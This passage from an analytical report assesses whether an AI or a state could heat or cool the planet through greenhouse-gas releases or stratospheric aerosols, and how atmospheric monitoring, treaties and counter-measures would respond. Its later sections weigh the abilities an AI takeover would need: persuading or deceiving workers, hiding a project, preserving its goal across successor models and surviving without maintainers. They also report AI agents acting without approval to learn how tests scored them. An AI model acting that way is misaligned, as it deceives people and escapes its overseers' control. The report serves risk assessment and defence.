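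His argument assumes a government that wants a better climate. A government that wanted to cause a famine would not care about the shared benefits, but it would still face the penalties, which would probably be much worse. The expense would not deter a superpower. If costs stayed at $18 billion per degree, 4°C of cooling would cost about $72 billion a year, or 8% of what the United States spent on defence in 2023. But the cooling would also damage the government's own harvests.

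### Could many small actors do it instead?

In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner questioned the assumption that only a state could carry out solar geoengineering. They imagined environmental groups and individuals launching large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. Governments might tolerate this or even secretly sponsor it. Reynolds and Wagner concluded that the method appears technically possible and economically feasible, and that states could find it very expensive to control.

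Their point about control is persuasive, because a government can put pressure on one aircraft maker much more easily than on a million volunteers in fifty countries. Balloons also don't need new aircraft or long runways, so Horton and colleagues' argument does not apply to them directly.

The trouble is the number of balloons. If each one carried a kilogram, 12 million tons would take 12 billion balloons a year, or about three for every two people on Earth. Larger balloons would reduce the number but not solve the problem of cost. At about $40,000 for each ton lifted, the same cooling would cost

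12,000,000 × $40,000 = $480 billion a year,

nearly thirty times as much as with aircraft. Even a tenth of a degree would cost some $40–50 billion a year, and the volunteers would have to find that money again every year. For comparison, the whole of Smith's programme costs less than half as much for ten times the cooling.

Mass-producing the balloons might cut costs a lot, but costs would have to fall more than tenfold before large-scale cooling by private groups looked plausible. A state that secretly paid for the cooling would again be open to pressure if others found out. For now, scattered launches are more likely to cause a diplomatic crisis than a climatic one. An AI might recruit and coordinate the volunteers, but it would still have to buy the balloons and their payloads.

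### How much gas deliberate heating would need

Cooling would need a few million tons of a cheap material and aircraft that do not exist yet. Releasing the potent greenhouse gases in Vermeer's scenario would take no special aircraft, but the quantity needed would be enormous compared with what the industry makes.

Factories around the world produce very roughly 1 million tons of fluorinated greenhouse gases a year, mainly for refrigerators and air conditioners. If "a few hundred megatons" means 300 million tons, then

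300 million tons ÷ 1 million tons a year = 300 years of production.

If "a few hundred" means 200 or 400 million tons, the answer becomes 200 or 400 years, respectively. If the production figure were twice as high, making 300 million tons would still take 150 years. The world makes about 400 times as much of the plastic in Vermeer's comparison as of these gases.

The true figure is probably higher still. The calculation assumes that every factory gives up its entire output, whereas in reality most of the gas goes into sealed equipment and stays there for years. It also treats all the gases as equally good at heating the planet, and many common refrigerants break down far too soon. When a gas is released at a steady rate, the amount in the air levels off at

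yearly release × average lifetime.

A gas that lasts 15 years, released at 1 million tons a year, would never build up to more than about 15 million tons, a twentieth of what the scenario requires. Only the longest-lived gases would accumulate for centuries, and they are a small part of current production.

Production of the main group of refrigerants is also supposed to shrink by at least 80% over about three decades under the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

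This is consistent with the RAND study, which named large-scale chemical manufacturing as one of the things an AI would have to organise, and it shows how large that requirement is. Someone who seized every existing plant would have less than 1% of the capacity needed to complete the release in one year, and about 3% of the capacity needed to complete it in ten.

### Weather warfare and the 1977 treaty

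The United States tried to use the weather as a weapon during the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1972, its aircraft secretly flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Laos and neighbouring countries. Military analysts later estimated that the seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in some places, but could not verify this because nobody knew how much rain would have fallen without it.

The case shows that a government may be willing to manipulate the weather in secret during a war, but it is poor evidence that one could manipulate the climate. Cloud seeding works only where suitable clouds already exist, affects a limited area and stops when the flights stop. Secrecy was also easier because extra rain in a monsoon looks much like ordinary rain. Even so, an American newspaper columnist exposed the programme in 1971.

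The scandal helped produce an international ban on hostile environmental modification, usually called ENMOD. The United Nations adopted its text in December 1976 and opened it for signature in May 1977. Countries that join promise not to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. These thresholds are low, with "widespread" meaning several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meaning a period of months or about a season. An attempt to dry out the Sahel or freeze harvests would easily meet them.

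The ENMOD treaty has three weaknesses. It allows peaceful uses, so a government that caused a drought while trying to cool its own cities could argue that the ban did not apply. Only about 80 countries have joined. And a country that suspects a violation takes its complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The United States and China, the two countries best able to change the climate alone, are both parties to the treaty and permanent members of the Council, so either could veto an investigation of itself.

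### Small releases and the reaction to them

Peaceful experiments have been tiny, and several failed because people objected. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed to release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less than an ordinary aircraft flight emits, from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure the effect on the surrounding air. Talati, a member of the independent advisory committee Harvard then set up, describes what followed in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025). In 2021 the team planned a flight in Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. Indigenous Sami leaders strongly opposed the flight, the committee recommended against it, and the team called it off. The researchers then considered an American site but cancelled the whole experiment in March 2024.

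A team from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, without consulting the public first. Residents and local officials learned the full scope only afterwards. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment, but the city council stopped the experiment.

After Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released two balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering. The company continued in the United States. Its reported total release of about a tenth of a ton is roughly one part in 120 million of what 1°C of cooling needs each year, and SRM360 thinks its method cannot feasibly grow to a useful scale. The case supports part of what Reynolds and Wagner predicted, because a very small company caused an international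 dispute, but it does not support the idea that such companies could change the temperature.

Stardust Solutions has much more money. Talati reports that the start-up raised $60 million from venture capitalists and billionaires to develop a reflective particle, which it intends to patent and sell to governments. By December 2025 it had begun lobbying the US government but had no outside oversight and had published no peer-reviewed research, though it promised to publish results in early 2026. Sixty million dollars would pay for about a day of spraying at Smith's estimate for 1°C, so Stardust is far from being able to cool the planet itself. But governments could buy a finished technology from it and avoid doing some of the research themselves.

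Lazard argues that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. Public funding is growing too. A British government agency is funding 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments under an independent oversight committee. But Poulin reports that the American states of Tennessee and Florida have banned the use of solar geoengineering. Talati worries that hostility to open research will push the work into companies and armed forces, where fewer people would know about it.

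### What better planning could speed up

In *An assessment of the infrastructural and temporal barriers constraining a near-term implementation*, Smith (2024) argues that the world could not begin spraying at short notice in an emergency, although computer models of SAI often assume it could. The particles cool the planet quickly once they are in the air, but the aircraft to put them there do not exist. Smith advises modellers to allow roughly two decades between a funded decision to launch and reaching the target.

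An AI that was very good at planning could shorten some of the preparation. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* lists the research needed for a responsible decision and estimates how long each piece would take: 3–6 months for studies of how to convert existing aircraft, 3–6 months for an analysis of the sulphur supply, 6–9 months for a feasibility study of a new aircraft, and 1–2 years for detailed regional climate simulations. Most of this is work on paper or on computers, which capable AI systems could probably do much faster.

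Experiments in the real atmosphere are slower. Reflective allows 4–8 years for an experiment to follow particles as they grow and spread, and 3–8 years for new instruments to observe the stratosphere. The stages before monitored cooling would take 10–22 years if done one after another, and would cost about $0.4–1.4 billion in total. AI could help design the experiments and interpret the results, but the particles would still take months to spread around the world.

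Someone who did not care about side effects could skip most of this research. The delay it causes protects the public from a careless programme but would do little to slow a malicious one, whose main delay would be manufacturing.

The aircraft design described above would need about seven years of development, even with modified versions of existing engines. A military crash programme might save several years by avoiding civil certification, but at a much higher price. Each aircraft would then take about two years to build. The plan for the first fleet adds only about six aircraft a year, and at that rate a fleet of 380 would take more than sixty years. Smith's two-decade figure is already based on much faster production. Software can improve a design or a schedule, but workers or machines still have to make the wings and engines, and pilots have to test the aircraft at 20 kilometres.

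It is harder to predict how long consent would take. Aircraft makers need their governments' approval, and operators need airfields in other countries, which can withdraw permission at any point over several decades. An unusually persuasive AI might obtain some of these agreements sooner, but it would also have to keep them after people began to blame the aircraft for a drought somewhere.

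## Would anyone notice in time? Evidence from atmospheric monitoring

RAND's heating scenario depends on an AI evading international monitoring. The best test of that monitoring came in the 2010s, when factories apparently kept making a banned greenhouse gas. Scientists noticed, but about five years passed before the news came out. The RAND scenario calls for roughly a thousand times as much gas, so scientists would detect it much sooner. It is less certain that anyone would act on the news.

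### How scientists find an unexpected gas

A long-lived gas spreads through the whole lower atmosphere within a year or two, so scientists can estimate the world's emissions from measurements at a few places far from any factory. Two networks do this at a total of 13 remote sites, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA runs one network and an international group of researchers runs the other, so each can check the other's results.

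The instruments measure concentrations, and scientists work out the emissions from the way those change:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed during the year.

Scientists can detect new emissions of a gas by measuring how fast its concentration falls, as they did with CFC-11, which manufacturers used in insulating foam and cooling equipment. CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the air on average, so natural processes destroy about 2% of it each year. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) found that the gas's concentration fell by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012, so new emissions must have been replacing about 1.2% a year. From 2014 to 2018 the concentration fell by only 0.5% a year, so emissions were replacing about 1.5%. By this rough calculation, emissions rose by a quarter, which matches NOAA's figure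 of 25%.

The same measurements give a first indication of where a gas is emitted. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so the concentration is a little higher in the hemisphere with more of the sources. For CFC-11, that difference grew after 2012, and Chipperfield and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the new emissions were mostly in the Northern Hemisphere.

To find the region a gas is coming from, scientists need stations downwind of industry. When polluted air passes over a station, the concentration of the gas jumps briefly, and researchers use wind records to trace the air back to where it picked up the gas. After many such plumes, they can work out which geographic pattern of emissions best explains the readings. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes doing this with data from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan.

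### The CFC-11 case

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. They then reported production close to zero, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Emissions should then have declined slowly as old foam and equipment leaked the CFC-11 they still held. Instead, emissions rose, and a large part of the increase came from eastern China.

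| Period | World emissions (thousand tons a year) | Eastern China (thousand tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world totals are uncertain by about 10,000 tons either way. NOAA puts the increase at 13,000 tons a year, give or take 7,000. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of it, give or take 40 percentage points. The researchers could not assign the remainder to any region.

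The extra emissions began in 2012–2013, and scientists first reported them publicly in 2018. A follow-up study in 2019 traced much of the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By the end of that year, world emissions had returned to their earlier level. The episode lasted six or seven years, most of them before the public report. A small change in a slow decline is hard to tell from natural variation, and researchers also had to consider whether old foam was leaking faster.

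Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the fall in CFC-11 emissions to a Chinese government crackdown that followed the scientific findings and other investigations. "We raised a red flag," said Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led the 2018 study. But emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018, partly before the public report. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, say only that "perhaps" timely reporting, and later action by industry and government in China, prevented a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

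Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the total unexpected emissions up to 2019 at 120,000–440,000 tons. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how fast emissions would have fallen if everyone had obeyed the ban. The climate effect was small. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China* equates the extra gas from eastern China with about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, a tenth of the United Kingdom's emissions.

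### How RAND's scenario compares

The RAND scenario would require 300 million tons of gas, about 700 to 2,500 times as much as the whole CFC-11 episode released. Spread evenly over fifty years, that would be 6 million tons a year, over 450 times the increase that scientists detected.

The gas already in the air gives another comparison. If 56,000 tons of emissions replaced about 1.2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, the atmosphere held roughly

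56,000 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 5 million tons.

One year of the fifty-year release would therefore add about as much gas as all the CFC-11 that decades of industry had left in the air. A release that large would probably be noticed within months, rather than after a five-year delay as in the CFC-11 case, and the heat it trapped would be further evidence. So concealment looks like one of the least plausible steps in RAND's scenario.

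The CFC-11 case is a weaker guide to what would happen after detection. The likely culprits were ordinary businesses supplying foam makers, and their government had the power to shut them down and good reason to do so. If a government were making the gas itself, other countries would need to put pressure on it. If an AI had taken control of the factories, knowing their location would help only if people could still get in and switch them off.

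### Spotting solar geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) leaves a less lasting record than a persistent gas, because its particles soon fall out of the atmosphere. But SAI works by blocking sunlight, and satellites can measure that. During about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day, one instrument on the International Space Station measures sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere and records how much the air blocks at each height.

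Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, tested whether such an instrument could detect a fairly small programme. They simulated steady releases of 1 and 2 million tons of sulphur a year (2 and 4 million tons of sulphur dioxide), calculated what the instrument would record, and allowed for measurement errors and natural variation in the stratosphere. The layer of particles took about two years to build up in the model, after which the signal was on the order of ten times the normal range of variation. The smaller release did not stand out during the first month.

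The smaller release would eventually cool the planet by about 0.1–0.3°C. It is well below the 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year that dried out the Sahel in the simulation by Haywood and colleagues. The result from Lange and colleagues suggests that a programme big enough to ruin a region's climate would be visible from orbit, though it comes from one climate model with a single release point, and they did not look for the smallest detectable programme.

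Other signs would appear sooner. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, asked whether a country could change its neighbours' climate without their knowledge. They considered two detection methods available to civilians. Satellites that already track sulphur from industrial sites could pick up the fresh plumes, and observers could see the fleet of aircraft. Smith and colleagues concluded that outsiders could discover any programme large enough to affect other countries long before those effects occurred. Tiny experiments could stay secret, but would have a negligible effect at the surface.

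Reflective, a non-profit that plans research on SAI, agrees that a programme large enough to matter to the climate would probably be noticed. It has proposed a 12–18 month modelling project to work out the minimum detectable release for different places and times. Nobody can yet give a single reliable figure for that minimum.

### Who did it, and did it cause the drought?

Finding out who is behind a large programme should be fairly easy, because it would need many aircraft and bases to fly them from. The particles are harder to trace. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) notes that winds mix them until nobody can tell whose they are, and proposes that operators use particles with built-in tags. Countries could then audit one another's releases under a shared agreement. Tags would help much less against a government that refused to take part.

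A country that suffers a drought will want to know whether the spraying caused it, even after identifying the operator. Petchetti and Visioni (2026) studied a related problem in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*. They trained a statistical program to distinguish simulations of five ways of spraying, all aimed at the same global temperature, using only yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. The program learned from two simulations of each strategy and then tried to identify a third.

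It became reliable only 8–14 years after the spraying began. At best it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. No single measure in a single region did better than 60%, because the differences between strategies were small and scattered around the world. Global temperature was almost useless, since every strategy had been designed to produce the same global temperature.

These were careful, coordinated strategies. Petchetti and Visioni cite an earlier study of seven uncoordinated programmes, each spraying at a different latitude, in which the latitude could be identified from the climate response within about two years. Spraying in only one hemisphere, which does the most damage to the tropical rains, would probably be easier to recognise. Two years could still be too long for people whose harvests had failed. Identifying a pattern of spraying also does not prove that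 it caused a particular drought, so an accused government could deny responsibility.

### The state of monitoring in 2026

Some of these methods depend on aging instruments. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* warns that several important monitoring systems, especially those that observe the stratosphere, will reach the end of their lives before replacements are working. Even a short gap can make it harder to separate a human influence from natural changes. Reflective wants researchers to review the schedules every few years and fill any gaps with balloons or research flights. New satellites would take more than five years from the first large-scale funding.

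The European Space Agency considered a far more sensitive satellite but did not select it for launch. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* that it could have detected very small releases of sulphur dioxide within days and followed the particles as they spread.

More recently, the US government started building a detection system for solar geoengineering, according to a New York Times report cited in Jezebel's *Does It Make Sense to Treat Solar Geoengineering Like Nuclear Weapons Testing?* Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles could help develop the measuring tools needed for any decision about the technology.

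Losing some satellites would matter most for research, for detecting small releases and for disputes about side effects. It would matter less for a programme on a dangerous scale, because people could still see the aircraft. The networks that detected the CFC-11 emissions also sample air at the ground, so they do not need satellites.

### Stopping the source and dealing with what is left

Closing the factories is the simplest response to deliberate heating. It would stop further production but would not deal with the gas already in storage, in products or in the air.

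Most of the illegally produced CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which releases it slowly. NOAA estimates that the unreported production added 90,000–725,000 tons to the world's stock of unreleased gas, possibly more than had escaped by 2019. Owners could in principle collect the foam and destroy the gas, but the foam is spread through a great many buildings and appliances. Gas held in tanks at a few sites would be much easier to seize and destroy safely.

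Nobody has a practical way to remove such dilute gases from the whole atmosphere. People could try to offset their warming with SAI, but this would be difficult to do at the necessary scale. Lange and colleagues cite a model in which 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year produces a cooling of about 1.8–2.1 watts per square metre. Cancelling 16 watts, the forcing in the heating example used earlier, would take at least

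20 × (16 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 150 million tons a year,

or about ten Pinatubos annually, even before allowing for the lower effectiveness of very large releases.

Offsetting 2 watts looks more realistic, but it would need nearly twice the fleet described for 1°C of cooling, and even that smaller fleet is about two decades away. Operators would then have to keep flying for as long as the gas lasted, which is centuries or longer for the most persistent gases. The world would have replaced one danger with a long-term risk of termination shock. SAI could still be worth using to get through the worst decades, particularly if a programme already existed for other reasons.

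### Countering someone else's cooling

If the threat were unwanted cooling, governments could impose sanctions or attack the aircraft. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) considers a technical alternative called counter-geoengineering. A country could release something that warms the planet (countervailing), or it could remove the reflective particles or make them ineffective (neutralising), for example by causing them to clump together and fall sooner.

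Parker and colleagues thought the threat would be credible only if the countermeasure cost less than the damage the country expected from the cooling, and if its side effects on health and the environment were acceptable. Nobody would believe a threat that risked mass casualties at home. The countermeasure would also have to leave the atmosphere about as quickly as the particles it opposed. They compared a warming gas that lasted for thousands of years to a "doomsday device", because it would go on heating the planet long after the spraying had ended.

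A simple two-country game shows why a credible threat might work. Suppose country A wants solar geoengineering and country B would suffer from it. The numbers below are illustrative, but their ranking follows Parker and colleagues' assumptions.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 0 | 0 |
| A sprays and B does nothing | 1 | −2 |
| A sprays and B counters it | −1 | −1 |

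Once A starts spraying, B does better by responding, because −1 is less bad than −2. A can foresee this and prefers 0 to −1, so it does not start. B therefore has, in effect, a veto without using the countermeasure.

The result depends on each country knowing what the other wants. In practice, either might bluff, or commit itself in advance to make the other give way. Parker and colleagues feared that the two could then keep escalating, with one cooling the stratosphere while the other warmed the air below, and put everyone at risk. A single country could also use its veto to block a programme that nearly all the others wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. But they thought there would be more time to negotiate than in a nuclear standoff, because both spraying and countering would take months or years to have a clear effect.

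Parker and colleagues preferred neutralising to countervailing. Neutralising would reverse the original act without adding a new source of warming, and other governments might see it as less hostile. But neither method exists, and they hoped nobody would ever develop either one. Neutralising would also save only limited time, since most of the particles would be gone within two years of the last flight anyway.

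The threat would be even weaker against a malicious attacker. In the game, A is assumed to want a pleasant climate and to give up when it cannot have one. An attacker who wanted to cause harm might welcome a contest that disturbed the climate further. A country preparing to countervail by warming the planet on demand would also be building some of the capacity that a heating attack requires, and an attacker could try to take over that capacity.

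### Does slowness protect people?

The answer depends on how quickly people act compared with how quickly the gas builds up. For the same heating attack, which adds 16 watts per square metre at a steady rate, the table shows the extra warming that would eventually follow if people stopped the attack after a given time and the gas already released stayed in the air. The response factor is again 0.76°C per watt.

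| Time until people stop the release | If the full release would take 50 years | If the full release would take 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5°C | 2.4°C |
| 7 years, about as long as the CFC-11 case | 1.7°C | 8.5°C |
| 20 years | 4.9°C | 12°C (release complete) |

A response as slow as the one to CFC-11 would still prevent most of the warming from the fifty-year attack. The remaining 1.7°C, added to the warming people have already caused, would do serious and lasting damage, but it is far below the roughly 20°C that would leave no refuge. The ten-year attack would be much more dangerous if people took seven years to stop it, but it would need an industry about thirty times the size of today's, which would take years to build and would attract attention.

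People would have time to respond mainly because the gas builds up slowly, not because the ocean slows the warming, and that time helps only if they act on the measurements. If a government waits for the temperature to rise, much more warming will already be unavoidable. A slow onset gives better protection against stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), because its cooling fades soon after the flights stop.

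People can watch a problem grow and still fail to stop it, as they have with carbon dioxide. Scientists have measured its rise continuously since 1958, and emissions have grown for most of that time. The comparison is only partly fair, because billions of people depend on the energy that produces carbon dioxide, whereas hardly anyone would benefit from hundreds of megatons of a far more potent gas. A hostile superpower would be harder to stop, since it could ignore the findings and veto a UN investigation.

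SRM360 suggests that governments could agree on a joint response to unilateral solar geoengineering and announce it in advance. They could do the same for potent greenhouse gases by agreeing on rules for inspections, sanctions and plant closures. This would shorten the political part of the delay, which better instruments cannot reduce.

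## Tests of the abilities an AI would need

Preventing such an attack would be less urgent if no AI could carry it out. By late 2026, AI systems could out-argue champion debaters and do research-level physics calculations for a few dollars. Running a chemical industry is a much bigger task. Of RAND's four requirements, survival without human maintainers looks furthest from being met. But an AI that people had put in charge of solar geoengineering could do harm without meeting any of them.

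### A harmful objective

The best recent evidence on what AI systems pursue when nobody is directing them comes from computer break-ins. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI's AI agents had acted without approval, mostly to learn how a test would score them. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that in several cyber incidents its own models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks, but it found no goals beyond those tasks.

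These findings show that AI systems sometimes take serious actions that nobody approved. They do not show a system that has the goal of hurting people, let alone killing everyone. However, a person could give an AI a harmful goal, and this may be the easiest way to meet RAND's requirement. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but people who download a model can often remove that training.

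The AI would also have to preserve its goal for decades, because a heating attack might take fifty years. Developers replace their models every year or so, so the AI would have to keep itself in use or pass its goal on to its successors. Incidents that lasted hours or days are weak evidence about whether an AI could do that.

Recklessness is more relevant to unintended heating by AI-run industry, which requires only that AI systems pursue their tasks and give too little weight to the damage.

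### Planning an industry and running one

AI systems are already very good at some of the technical work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers nobody had published. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The AI agents got no hints, but they could search the literature and write programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each, and it solved 92% without internet access. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved 54% with internet access.

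Each problem had one correct answer, which a program could check, and known methods were enough to find it. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists usually reach such problems late in their work, after they have built a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned the question into a calculation. AI agents had already solved famous open problems in mathematics, but as of October 2026 they had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

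Planning a huge chemical industry would be different again, because the planner would learn about some mistakes only after months of construction, and success would depend on suppliers, permits and customers as well as physics. To complete RAND's release in ten years, the industry would have to grow about thirtyfold, or double nearly five times. If each doubling took two years, the expansion alone would take about a decade.

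Computers control much of a large chemical plant, so someone who broke into the control system might be able to change a temperature or close a valve. Disrupting a plant this way is much easier than keeping it producing, because production also needs deliveries, storage, inspections and repairs. Staff can also usually shut the equipment down by hand.

An AI could hire people to do the physical work, or it could use robots. Factory robots are good at repetitive jobs in places that their owners have arranged around them. Repairs are harder to automate because the faults differ and often turn up in awkward places, and the robots themselves break down. They would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a plant needed 20 repairs a day and robots did 99% of them correctly. There would be

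20 × 0.01 = 0.2 failed repairs a day,

or one every five days, and some of those failures could stop production or cause a leak. The most convincing evidence of physical control would be a large chemical works that robots had built, supplied and repaired for several years without human help. Nobody has run one. Until somebody does, an AI that wanted such an industry would depend on a human workforce, which makes persuasion and deception more important.

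### How persuasive AI has become

Persuasion is the required ability that AI systems have come closest to achieving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. In the first experiment, these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

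The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
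| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

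In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

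### Persuasion in everyday use

All of those participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade its users. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, starting with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

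Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was just detectable, but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure does not fully explain the result. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. A brief aside is probably much less persuasive than a long discussion.

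Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told it to be restrained, and a company could have trained a model specifically to persuade. A more determined attempt might therefore have a larger effect, but it would also be easier to detect.

### Why an industry is harder to enlist

People in these experiments gave up a few pence or changed a number on a survey. Building an industry would take thousands of workers, a lot of money and the consent of several governments, all for many years. An effect that mostly disappears within ten months would not be enough, although an AI could keep talking to the same people.

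How hard this is depends on whom the AI has to persuade. Hackenburg's team found that 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. If ten officials all had to change their minds, and each had the same independent chance of doing so, the probability would be

0.48¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,500. Officials with lawyers and advisers would presumably be harder to win over than people taking part in an online survey. But the AI does not need any particular welder or engineer. It can look for people who want the work and offer them wages instead of arguments.

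Secrecy is a much harder test, because one suspicious employee could expose the project. Suppose 1,000 people worked on it and each had a 1% chance of raising the alarm in a given year. The probability that all of them kept quiet would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. An AI could improve those odds by giving the staff a false explanation of their work, and the results on false claims suggest that many would believe it. But the explanation would also have to satisfy scientists who could measure the gas in the air. An AI would therefore probably find it much easier to recruit helpers than to keep the project secret.

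### Survival without human maintainers

A large data centre can cope with some broken machines, because its software moves the work to others. Suppose 5% of the machines failed each year and nobody replaced them. The share still working after *t* years would be roughly

e^(−0.05*t*).

If an illustrative 5% of the AI's machines failed each year and none were replaced, about half would be left after 14 years and about 8% after 50. This calculation understates the AI's difficulty because it leaves out the cooling and power supply that all the machines share, where one serious fault could stop them all at once. Most power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. Solar panels do not, but their cables and electronics wear out, and they need batteries to supply power at night.

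To last indefinitely, an AI would have to make its own spare parts. Chip factories are among the most complicated industrial sites, and they depend on very pure materials and specialised machines from many countries. The AI would need automated versions of those suppliers, the mines and refineries they rely on, and the transport between them.

Survival without people is therefore the requirement furthest from being met. An AI that could survive alone could surely run a chemical industry with human help, but the reverse is not necessarily true. An AI might still outlast a few months of disruption using equipment and fuel already in place.

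To heat the planet deliberately, an AI would need control of physical systems more than the ability to survive, because the greenhouse gases would keep warming the planet after its computers had stopped. Survival matters more for the waste-heat route that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the machines would have to keep expanding after the heat had driven away or killed the people who could repair them.

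### Training an AI to control the climate

If an AI were in charge of an existing solar geoengineering programme, the programme's operators would supply the aircraft, authority and maintenance, so the AI would not have to seize anything or deceive anyone.

Engineers can already control such a programme in simulations with simpler methods. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as a control problem like those in other branches of engineering. Much like a thermostat, a feedback controller compares the temperature with a target and adjusts the next injections to reduce the difference. A common version tracks the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.

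Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, argued that so few quantities described the problem too crudely, because naive stratospheric aerosol injection could be catastrophic for some regions and lead to serious conflicts between countries. They suggested reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. The program would choose where, when and how much to spray, and the reward would measure how good the resulting climate was.

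Nobody could let a program learn to control stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) by trial and error on the real planet, and detailed climate models are slow. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold therefore proposed training the program on an emulator, a neural network trained to imitate a climate model that runs much faster. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an emulator, trained on 20,000 emissions scenarios, that calculated each step about 1,000 times faster than the simple climate model it copied. The researchers used it to train programs that choose emissions policies. This is an easier problem than SAI because the emulator has to predict only the global average temperature.

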